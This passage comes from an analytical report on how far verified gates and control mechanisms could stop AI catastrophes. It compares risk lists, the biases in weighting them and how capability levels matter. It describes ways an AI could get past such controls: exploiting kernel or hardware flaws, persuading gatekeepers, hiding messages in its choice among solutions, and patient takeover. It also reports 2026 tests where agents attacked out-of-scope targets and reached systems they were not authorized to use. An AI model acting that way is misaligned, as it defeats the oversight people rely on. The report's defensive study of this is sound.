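| AI race | Hardly | Competition is a pressure, not an act | An arms race also produces autonomous weapons, whose commands a gate can check |
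| Organizational risks | Partly | A gate can block a leak of model weights but not the neglect of safety research | A leak may do no harm until somebody misuses the model |
| Rogue AIs | Partly | Gates work while humans control them | Whether the AI acts early or waits |

A list of causes is hard to use for this purpose because one cause can act through many channels, and several causes can contribute to one catastrophe. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, its AI system leaks, and someone with malicious intent uses it. This chain includes three of their four causes.

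If all three are necessary, they belong to the same minimal cut set, and each has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100 percent. Dividing the risk between the race and the malicious user then requires a convention. One option is to assign the whole chain to its last step, but a different convention would give different weights.

Chin's six risks are closer to pathways. He chose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offense, and a sudden loss of control because AI companies commonly test for the relevant capabilities. He added the other three because they differ in kind and because people increasingly regard them as credible.

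| Risk | Could gates stop it? | Reason | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Partly | Making a weapon requires materials and machines | Nuclear weapons belong here too, but a false warning can reach them through a human |
| Cyber offense | Partly | Attacks pass through networks and equipment that can have gates | Whether attackers run their own models |
| Sudden loss of control | Partly | The AI needs resources that humans still control at first | Whether the AI gets permission before it attacks |
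| Gradual loss of control | Hardly | The harm comes from many lawful acts | Whether to count limits on automating courts and police |
| Environmental risk | Disputed | Data centers use electricity, which is easy to meter | The gate would check the company that runs the building, not the AI |
| Geopolitical risk | Hardly | Almost any event could trigger the war | Whether to count a gate on the final launch order |

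The third list comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part about severe risks, which, according to the European Commission, applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign must always assess four "specified systemic risks".

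| Specified risk | Could gates stop it? | Reason | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN attacks or accidents | Partly | As in Chin's list | Accidents may be easier to stop, since nobody looks for a way around the gate |
| Loss of control | Partly | As in Chin's sudden loss of control | Whether the definition covers a gradual loss of influence |
| Cyber offence | Partly | As in Chin's list | As in Chin's list |
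| Harmful manipulation | Hardly | The output is speech | A gate could limit mass messages, but the target may be a single decision-maker |

The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In a gradual loss of influence, every model may still do what its user asks, so that scenario does not fit the definition well. But companies must also look for risks beyond the four the Code specifies, and its examples include concentration of power and risks to democratic processes and the environment. An estimate based only on the four specified risks would omit the others.

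The base example's interception rates can be applied to each list, weighting its scenarios equally. For the Code, the rates are 80 percent for CBRN, 50 percent for cyber offence, 20 percent for loss of control and zero for manipulation, which average 37.5 percent. This happens to match the first analyst's result, although the Code has manipulation where the first analyst had gradual loss of influence.

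Chin's list gives an estimate of 25 percent if gates do nothing about the last three risks. If a limit on data-center emissions worked as well as the limit on potent greenhouse gases in the RAND example, with a rate of 0.8, that one disputed cell would raise the estimate to 38 percent.

The calculation for Hendrycks and colleagues' list requires more guesswork. Suppose malicious use gets 0.65 (the average of the pandemic and cyberattack rates), rogue AIs get 0.2 and the AI race gets zero. Organizational risks could plausibly get anything from zero to 0.8, depending on the accident. The share is then between 21 and 41 percent.

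### Which of Chin's dimensions predict gateability?

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, which might make it possible to predict where gates work without studying every scenario separately. Linearity and polarity look most promising. A linear risk proceeds from one step to the next, whereas a non-linear one involves feedback or cascading failures. Polarity describes whether the harm comes from a single agent or from several interacting.

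Chin classifies CBRN weapons, cyber offense and sudden loss of control as linear and single-agent, and gradual loss of control as non-linear and multi-agent. This fits the base example, where gates stop some of the first three and none of the fourth. It also makes sense because a linear pathway may have a step that cannot be skipped, and a developer can gate one agent more easily than all the agents in an economy.

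But there are exceptions in both directions. Chin classifies a sudden takeover as linear, but a patient AI like the one in *AI 2027* could get past most gates. Chin also classifies environmental risk as linear, although it builds up continuously and no single event triggers the harm. The flash crash of 2010 involved many interacting programs and strong feedback, but a trading halt can stop such a crash.

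A better predictor might be whether the dangerous acts all pass through one place or appear in one shared record, as orders do at an exchange. Chin's seven dimensions don't include this property, though linearity and polarity partly reflect it.

The remaining dimensions bear on other parts of the problem:

- Intent helps predict substitution, which is less of a problem with accidents.
- Entity, meaning whether a human or an AI acts, affects where the gate should be.
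- Competency separates harm from an AI that succeeds at something dangerous from harm caused by its failures. A simple rule may catch a blunder that a capable AI would avoid.
- Reach concerns whether the harm falls on outsiders. If it does, the company that could install a gate has less reason to pay for one.
- Order separates direct effects from reactions to them, such as a war over a rival's AI, which a gate may be unable to reach.

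Six risks are too few to show which dimension matters most. The first three have identical values on five of the seven dimensions, so any of those five could explain why gates work better for them. Chin also acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. For example, he rates competency in the gradual scenario as "variable" in his discussion but "competent" in his summary table.

### Why people's weights follow the list

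Few experts would knowingly give every category the same weight. But psychologists have found that how a list is divided affects people's judgments even when they try to estimate each probability properly.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) varied the structure of a fault tree for a car that fails to start, including which causes it left out and how it divided the rest. Their main findings were that people were quite insensitive to omissions, and that they judged a branch more important when it was split in two. More detail on the whole tree, or on some of its branches, had only small effects.

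A longer description of an AI scenario such as gradual disempowerment might not change its weight much, but splitting it under separate headings for jobs, culture and government might.

If someone removes the ignition system branch from a fault tree, its probability should move to the branch for "all other problems". To use invented numbers, if people give ignition 15 percent and other problems 10 percent when the tree shows both, they should give other problems 25 percent when it omits ignition. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later confirmed that people do not transfer all of the missing probability, and tested three explanations for why people overlook omissions.

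One possible explanation was availability, where people forget causes they do not see on the tree. Another was ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to. The third was credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The experiment varied how credible the tree seemed, and separately examined which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. Availability was a widespread problem for such estimates, and ambiguity sometimes added to it.

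Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, gives the effect a mathematical form. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain "support", which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. When someone replaces a general description with a list of specific possibilities, the supports of the parts usually add up to more than the support of the whole, because the list brings to mind possibilities that the general description did not.

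Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "a gradual loss of influence" has a support of 2 and all other catastrophes together have 8. The gradual scenario then gets 20 percent, as in the base example. If "loss of paid work", "a culture shaped by AI" and "an automated state" replace it on the list, each with a support of 1, the three together get 3 / 11, or about 27 percent. Since gates stop half of the risk from the other scenarios in the base example, the effective share falls from 40 to 36 percent.

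In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related bias called partition dependence. People tend to start with equal probabilities for all the categories on a list and then adjust too little for what they know. Suppose an expert's considered weights are those of the base example, which give a share of 40 percent, but the weights she reports are halfway between those and equal weights. Her estimate of the share is then 39 percent with the original four categories, about 33 percent if the list divides the gradual loss of influence into three, and 46 percent if it divides the pandemic into three. The bias is smaller than for the three analysts at the start, who used equal weights, but it could still affect which safeguards get funded.

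The higher probability that people give to a divided list could still be closer to the truth, because a general label may lead them to forget real possibilities. Researchers can check answers about cars against repair records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes, so it is difficult to tell whether a longer list has corrected a mistake or introduced one.

### What surveys have found

A survey of researchers by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, published in 2021, was an early attempt to weight AI scenarios. Martin describes its results in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. Respondents estimated probabilities for an AI-driven war, destructive misuse, three takeover scenarios and "other". By median estimate, "other" received 20 percent, and war, misuse and "other" together received about 40 percent. Respondents' median confidence in their estimates was only 2 out of 7.

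A weight of 20 percent for "other" suggests that many respondents did not think the five named scenarios covered everything. Some described failures of automated infrastructure or a slow erosion of values. Martin used these answers to build a new list of catastrophes without an AI takeover, sorted by outcome: war, totalitarianism, "decay" (society becoming more fragile), and futures that lose great value without looking dystopian.

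The new list is more complete, but it doesn't make it easier to estimate what gates could intercept. A catastrophe caused by an AI-designed pathogen counts as war if an army uses the pathogen in an AI-driven war, but as decay if terrorists use it. Decay also includes unemployment, misinformation and addictive technology. A gate at the DNA synthesizer would treat the pathogen the same way in both cases and would do nothing about those other harms, so "decay" has no meaningful interception rate until somebody divides it further.

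In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a much larger survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, using the same kind of repeated estimation that SaferAI used for ransomware. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would have a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, which includes many events that would not count as catastrophes in this report.

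The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that governments and companies take no additional measures.

| Risk | Probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
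| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

These figures don't work as scenario weights because they are separate probabilities, not shares of one total. The five add up to 89.9 percent. Thirteen other risks each have a probability of at least 10 percent, and the remaining six each have at least 5 percent, so all 24 add up to at least about 250 percent.

The figures also don't determine the overall risk. If the four smaller risks in the table occurred only when the largest did, the probability of at least one of the five catastrophes would be 21.5 percent. If no two could occur together, it would be 89.9 percent. If the five were independent, it would be about 63 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this probability, and they note that the outcomes are probably correlated.

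Some of the categories also overlap by definition. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from abilities such as weapons design, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI for such purposes. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

If an analyst scaled the five figures to add up to 100 percent, these two categories would receive 47 percent of the weight. If the analyst treated them as the same risk and kept only the larger figure, they would receive 31 percent. "Competitive dynamics" raises the problem of causes again, because a race causes harm through the other risks on the list.

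The survey also divides some subjects more finely than others. Pandemics, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons share one category, but false information, disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared reality have one each. With equal weights, the three information risks would together get 12.5 percent of the total, and the shared category would get about 4 percent. Since gates work better on DNA orders than on messages, this division would lower the gateable share.

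The results also depend on the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most, the risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. The two questions also had different respondents, because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but could choose their top concerns from the whole list.

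### Better ways to use a list

An explicit "other" category at least makes the missing risk visible. Suppose it gets a weight of 0.2, the median in Clarke and colleagues' survey, and the base example's four scenarios share the remaining 0.8. Those four then contribute 32 percentage points to the effective share, and the unknown scenarios add between 0 and 20, for a total of 32 to 52 percent.

The lower end is more plausible because somebody usually has to think of a pathway before placing a gate on it, although a general limit on computing power or network traffic might stop a plan nobody foresaw. Russo and Kolzow's results suggest that 0.2 may be too low, since people tend to underestimate what a list leaves out. Asking experts to list missing scenarios before they assign the weights might help, but only for scenarios they can think of.

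An analyst can also calculate the share with several lists and publish all the results. With the invented rates used here, the Code gives 37.5 percent, Chin's list 25 to 38 percent, and Hendrycks and colleagues' list 21 to 41 percent. The choice of list affects the result about as much as a large improvement in the gates. Publishing all the results is more informative than averaging them, because the average would depend on how many lists of each kind the analyst happened to include.

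Agreement between lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists often draw on the same literature. Chin took three of his risks from the tests that AI companies already run, and the Code includes close equivalents of all three. Saeri and colleagues' 24 categories come from a review of 74 existing frameworks. Every list will also omit any risk that nobody has described.

A more demanding approach is to have a second team work out the pathways independently. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends this for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company said an AI would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and sufficient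 awareness of its own situation to do so. In tests, the model appeared to lack these abilities.

Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months. Among other things, they looked for ways an AI inside the company could cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, and found similar incidents that involved no AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the company over $460 million. In both incidents, one bad change passed through a trusted route without anyone needing to hide it.

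The reviewers also found that DeepMind's risk categories (misuse, machine learning research and misalignment) left out combinations, such as a person misusing an AI that is also misaligned. They described "precursor" pathways, in which today's model weakens the company's safeguards and a later model exploits this. A list that treats each model or category separately would miss these connections.

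A second analysis can raise the share of risk that gates could intercept, as well as lower it. Gates could have limited both accidents, because a program can require an update to run on a few thousand computers before it reaches millions, and can stop a trader's orders once they exceed a set number. An analyst who considered only secret sabotage would have missed pathways where gates work unusually well.

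Comparing two analyses can give a rough idea of how many pathways both have missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one team finds 10 pathways and another finds 8, with 5 in common, the second team found half of the first team's pathways. If it also found half of all pathways, there are 16 in total. The two teams together found 13, so about 3 are missing.

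This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI catastrophes. Teams that have read the same papers will find the same pathways more often than independent teams would, which makes the estimate of how many are missing too low. The estimate also counts pathways without measuring their risk, and a single missing pathway could carry more risk than the 13 the teams have found.

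## How the estimate depends on the capability level assumed

Two teams with the same list of scenarios could still disagree about the gateable share because they assume different AI capabilities. A gate that reliably stops today's agents may hardly delay the superintelligence in *AI 2027*. An estimate therefore needs a stated capability level, meaning what the analyst assumes the AI system in each scenario can do.

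### Two effects of rising capability

Greater capability can lower the interception rates, because more routes around each gate become usable. The adversary in the earlier example had two routes to a pandemic, with a 0.10 chance of success on the gated route and 0.07 on the other, so a perfect gate reduced his chance by 30 percent. Suppose a better AI adviser raises these chances to 0.50 and 0.45. The same gate now reduces his chance by only 10 percent, because the adviser improved his chance on the ungated route by a larger factor.

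Assuming more capable systems can also shift weight towards scenarios with few steps that a gate could check. An analyst who considers only today's agents would give a takeover little weight, because those agents cannot run an economy without people. Someone who assumes strongly superhuman systems might give it half of the total weight. Pandemics and cyberattacks would then make up a smaller share, even if they became no less likely.

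The table applies both effects to the base example. All the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Base weight | Base rate | Weight at a higher level | Rate at a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Cyberattack | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Takeover by an AI | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Effective share | | 40% | | 13% |

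Changing only the rates lowers the share by 20.5 points, to 19.5 percent, and changing only the weights lowers it by 10.5 points, to 29.5 percent. Together, these drops add up to more than the 27-point drop from changing both, because moving weight away from pandemics lowers the share less when the gates against pandemics work less well.

The weights depend on more than the assumed capability level. A takeover like the one in *AI 2027* also requires an AI with goals its developers did not intend, so someone who expects developers to solve that problem could assume superintelligence and still give takeover a low weight.

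Gates can also prevent more harm even as the share of risk they intercept falls, because total risk may well grow with capability, as it did in seven of SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios. If the probability of a catastrophe is 5 percent at the base level and 20 percent at the higher one, gates remove 2 percentage points of risk at the base level and 2.6 at the higher level. But the remaining risk grows from 3 percent to 17.4 percent.

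### The claim that gates bind any intelligence

Some advocates of proofs would reject the falling interception rates in this example. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In their view, secure hardware that accepts only certified programs cannot run a forbidden one, just as the laws of nature rule out a perpetual motion machine. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the goal as making harm impossible "according to the laws of physics".

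Moon and Varshney make a similar claim for software. Their soundness theorem holds for every action of the modelled type, so an AI gains nothing by choosing its actions more cleverly. They compare the gate to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when the active controls fail.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof of safety is enough. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since even the largest computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. They add that a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and that a malicious one will use it.

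This is roughly right for a fully described computer. In principle, one could check every state the machine can reach and end up with either a proof or a violation. It is less convincing for a physical device, which can't be described completely. A lock may be secure even though nobody knows enough about its materials to prove it. More worryingly, a proof based on an incomplete description can miss a real weakness.

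The comparison with control rods has a similar problem because a capable AI, unlike a reactor, might look for a way around its gate.

### What the proofs assume

Moon and Varshney's guarantee depends on effect exclusivity, the condition that every effect passes through the gate. Whether a deployment meets this condition depends on its operating system, chips, cables and staff, among other things, so a proof about the agentic framework cannot establish it.

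Moon and Varshney give an example of a failure below the gate. In 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that could give a program privileges it should not have. The flaw had been there for nearly a decade. Even with a flawless proof, an agentic framework on an affected computer might not have controlled everything the agent could do.

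A more capable AI is more likely to find a way around the gate. Suppose a computer has 20 undiscovered flaws, any of which would let an AI bypass the gate, and a particular AI has a 1 percent chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that the AI finds none is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. For a stronger AI with a 10 percent chance per flaw, facing the same computer, gate and proof, the probability is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent.

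Hardware can have flaws too. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have already compromised some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their machines. As a remedy, they describe Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to extend the proofs to the processors, memory and sensors, and to add a protocol that reveals tampering.

This would help, but it requires a description of every physical attack the device might face, which Tegmark and Omohundro list among the problems still to solve. They also note that a device that disables itself when it detects tampering lets an attacker switch it off. That hardly matters for a DNA synthesizer, but if the device controls a hospital's electricity, switching it off may be the attacker's aim.

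According to Moon and Varshney, a deployed gate can fail in three ways:

- The proof does not go through, in which case Dafny rejects it.
- An effect bypasses the interface they modelled.
- The policy leaves out something its designers cared about.

Dafny does not detect the last two. Moon and Varshney reply that such gaps leave an audit trail and that engineers can close them, whatever the AI's capability. This is a good reply for most software failures, because engineers can learn from one incident and prevent the next, but a poor one for an irreversible catastrophe, which a single bypass may be enough to cause.

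Human gatekeepers are another weak point. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they want to replace the small groups that control dangerous equipment with secure hardware that enforces precise conditions. But somebody has to choose those conditions and update them as circumstances change. The two suggest formal rules for this, such as a voting procedure, but an AI could try to persuade the voters.

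People can also weaken a sound mechanism without help from an AI. Tegmark and Omohundro report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". A proof that the lock opened only with the correct code would have been valid throughout, even though the code was easy to guess.

### Ammann's range

Ammann, who directs ARIA's programme, makes a more limited claim for guaranteed-safe AI. She says it is meant for systems more capable than those that could greatly help rogue actors cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. This range includes systems that might copy themselves to other computers or do AI research on their own. She thinks today's safety tests and training methods are probably inadequate for systems in this range, but containment can still work.

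The upper limit makes sense because a proof about a physical device can cover only the physics its designers know. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. He also suspects that the only general AI anyone could prove safe in advance is an imaginary design that needs an infeasible amount of computation.

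Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer to the problem of new physics. Today's theories seem completely accurate in some domains (quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to current AI systems), so a safety specification could require the system to stay where they are known to work. This is reasonable for present machines, but it assumes that people know where those domains end, and an AI that could discover new physics might show that they were wrong.

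A gate could also fail well before an AI reaches that limit. The attacks on verified systems used known physical effects that the proofs had left out. An AI could therefore defeat such a gate once it understood the machine better than the people who modelled it.

Manipulation is a problem throughout the range of capability levels. Ammann includes systems that people may no longer be able to interact with safely, because the systems could model and exploit human psychology. One critic asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, one that covers everything a person might do, or write a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting human psychology.

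Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim to have such a model, and note that an accurate and interpretable one would itself amount to a general AI. Their alternative, a model that lists everything a person might do, would block nearly every memo to the minister, as described earlier.

Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people decide. She considers it better suited to tasks such as running an electricity grid or a supply chain. For tasks with a formal specification, she also proposes limiting what the AI can communicate by requiring it to prove that its solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only submit that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information, so it cannot hide a message in its choice of solution.

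Many tasks have more than one correct solution, and Ammann would cap the information that the choice among them can carry. If 1,024 designs meet the specification, choosing one can convey 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. Ten bits are too few for a persuasive argument, but a thousand such tasks could convey 10,000 bits, enough for about 200 words of ordinary text. The gate would therefore need a running total as well as a limit for each task.

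The critic replied that advocates should estimate how much economically valuable work these systems could do if people may use them only where such proofs are possible. There seems to be no published estimate. The amount matters because competition would tempt companies to use the same AI without the gate for all other work. Most office work, such as writing a memo, has no single correct result.

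Another critic complains that advocates limit the approach to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that it is important. The complaint seems fair for the range as a whole. It doesn't apply to a simple gate that checks signatures on a DNA synthesizer, because that gate needs no model of human psychology. But such a gate wouldn't stop an AI from persuading the people who decide which sequences to sign.

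### Where late 2026 falls

In cybersecurity, the most capable systems appear to have passed the lower end of Ammann's range. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI identified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold described earlier.

This is a developer's assessment of its own model, but an outside test also suggests rapid change. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also reported in 2026 that agents under test had reached real systems they were not authorized to access.

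These incidents show that even leading developers can be wrong about what an agent can reach. An operator who installs a verified gate and assumes effect exclusivity could make the same mistake. The incidents do not refute Moon and Varshney's theorem, because it does not apply where effect exclusivity fails.

The evidence is weaker for other scenarios. The trial in which novices did laboratory work found no significant benefit from AI advice, although it used models from mid-2025. No published result appears to show an AI close to exploiting new physics. AI capabilities in late 2026 therefore seem to fall near the bottom of Ammann's range for cyberattacks and possibly below it for pandemics started by novices.

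An analyst should therefore choose a capability level for each scenario separately. If only the rate for gates against cyberattacks changes in the base example, falling from 0.5 to 0.3, the effective share drops from 40 percent to 36 percent, which is still well above the 13 percent at the higher capability level.

### Verified infrastructure built with AI help

Rising capability could also make gates more effective, because an AI that finds flaws can help remove them. Suppose engineers replaced most of the software in the earlier example and only 2 of the 20 flaws remained. With a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw, the stronger AI would have an 81 percent chance of finding neither, which is almost the same as the weaker AI's chance of finding none of the original 20.

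Ammann argues that proofs favour defenders more than bug-finding tools do, since attackers can use those tools too. If engineers prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, attackers have none of that kind to find. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI agents use such proofs when rewriting existing software. An agent would infer what the old program was meant to do, write a new version and prove that it meets the inferred specification. People would have to check the specification carefully, because the agent might mistake an old flaw for an intended feature.

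Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes the difficulty from experience. He worked mainly on formal verification for 12 years before turning to random testing, which offers no guarantees but finds real bugs in large programs. One of his examples is seL4, a verified operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof, or about 19 lines of proof per line of code. After adding one feature, its developers needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again.

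Larger systems are even harder to verify. Donaldson cites a study suggesting that proof length grows with the square of statement length, so doubling the length of a statement roughly quadruples the length of its proof. If engineers had to update a gate every month, they could not wait a year for each new proof.

AI can reduce this effort because a program of about 300 lines can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Dividing the work also helps, as Tegmark and Omohundro explain. If there are 2^n possible proofs of length n, a search for a proof of length 2n may have to consider 2^(2n) candidates. Splitting the proof into halves reduces this to 2^n + 2^n. When n is 20, that is about two million candidates instead of about a trillion. The difficult part is finding a good place to split the proof, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to help with that.

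Recent evidence is encouraging for small and medium-sized tasks. Donaldson thinks the best models of late 2025 are far better at formal proof than earlier ones, and with their help he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof tool he had never used. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes a benchmark of 849 tasks from eight verified software projects. The best AI agent solved over 80 percent of the tasks.

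Those tasks came from software that people had already designed and specified to make proofs possible. Verifying a whole system from scratch is much harder. *PROMISE* (April 2026) described AI proof generation as still far from scaling to large verification projects.

In a more ambitious attempt, described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) directed a small group of AI agents that built application software, a verified compiler and a processor in five weeks, and he submitted the processor's design for manufacture. He used consumer subscriptions and reviewed none of the proofs himself.

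The project is impressive, but the proofs cover only part of the chip. Of the 902 one-bit memory elements in the design Hickey first submitted, 288, or 32 percent, came from designs that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, presents the project as a single case that may not generalize to other researchers. The project does not show that an electricity company could do the same with its control software.

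He also points out that a proof checker cannot decide whether a specification matches what people want, or whether they understand what was proved. To help with the second problem, his agents restate each result in simpler terms and prove that the restatement follows from it. A reader who trusts the restatement may learn less than the original proof established, but won't learn anything false. Such restatements would also be useful for gates, since officials who approve a policy for a DNA synthesizer are unlikely to read Lean.

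Donaldson's new project, Keystone, deals with effect exclusivity more directly. With funding from ARIA, his team and collaborators in Switzerland plan to build verified software for running language models. This would leave an AI fewer ways to bypass its gate, though the hardware could still have flaws.

Dickson, who criticized the 2023 proposal for DNA synthesizers, doubts that AI will help soon enough. He accepts that it will help with proofs but thinks the harder work is to model the physical world and specify what counts as safe. He argues that human-level AI would only add more experts to problems that human experts have already spent millions of hours on. This argument is strong for biology but weaker for software, because a program is already written in a formal language and the recent progress has been mostly in software and mathematics.

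Even good verified software helps only where people install it. Small businesses may keep their old computers for years, and Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders do. Interception rates could therefore fall before they rise, even if verified systems eventually become cheap.

Interception rates at the higher capability level could rise if verified software and hardware spread in time. With rates of 0.9 for pandemics, 0.9 for cyberattacks and 0.3 for takeovers, the higher-level weights give an effective share of 42 percent instead of 13. These rates are as speculative as the pessimistic ones, but they show that greater capability does not necessarily lower the share.

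Most of the uncertainty comes from takeovers, which have half the weight at this level. If gates stopped every pandemic and cyberattack but only 5 percent of takeovers, the share would be 32.5 percent. To get back to 40 percent, gates would have to stop 20 percent of takeovers. Verified hardware could help by enforcing limits on computing power or robots, but it would not prevent a government from lifting those limits on an AI's advice.
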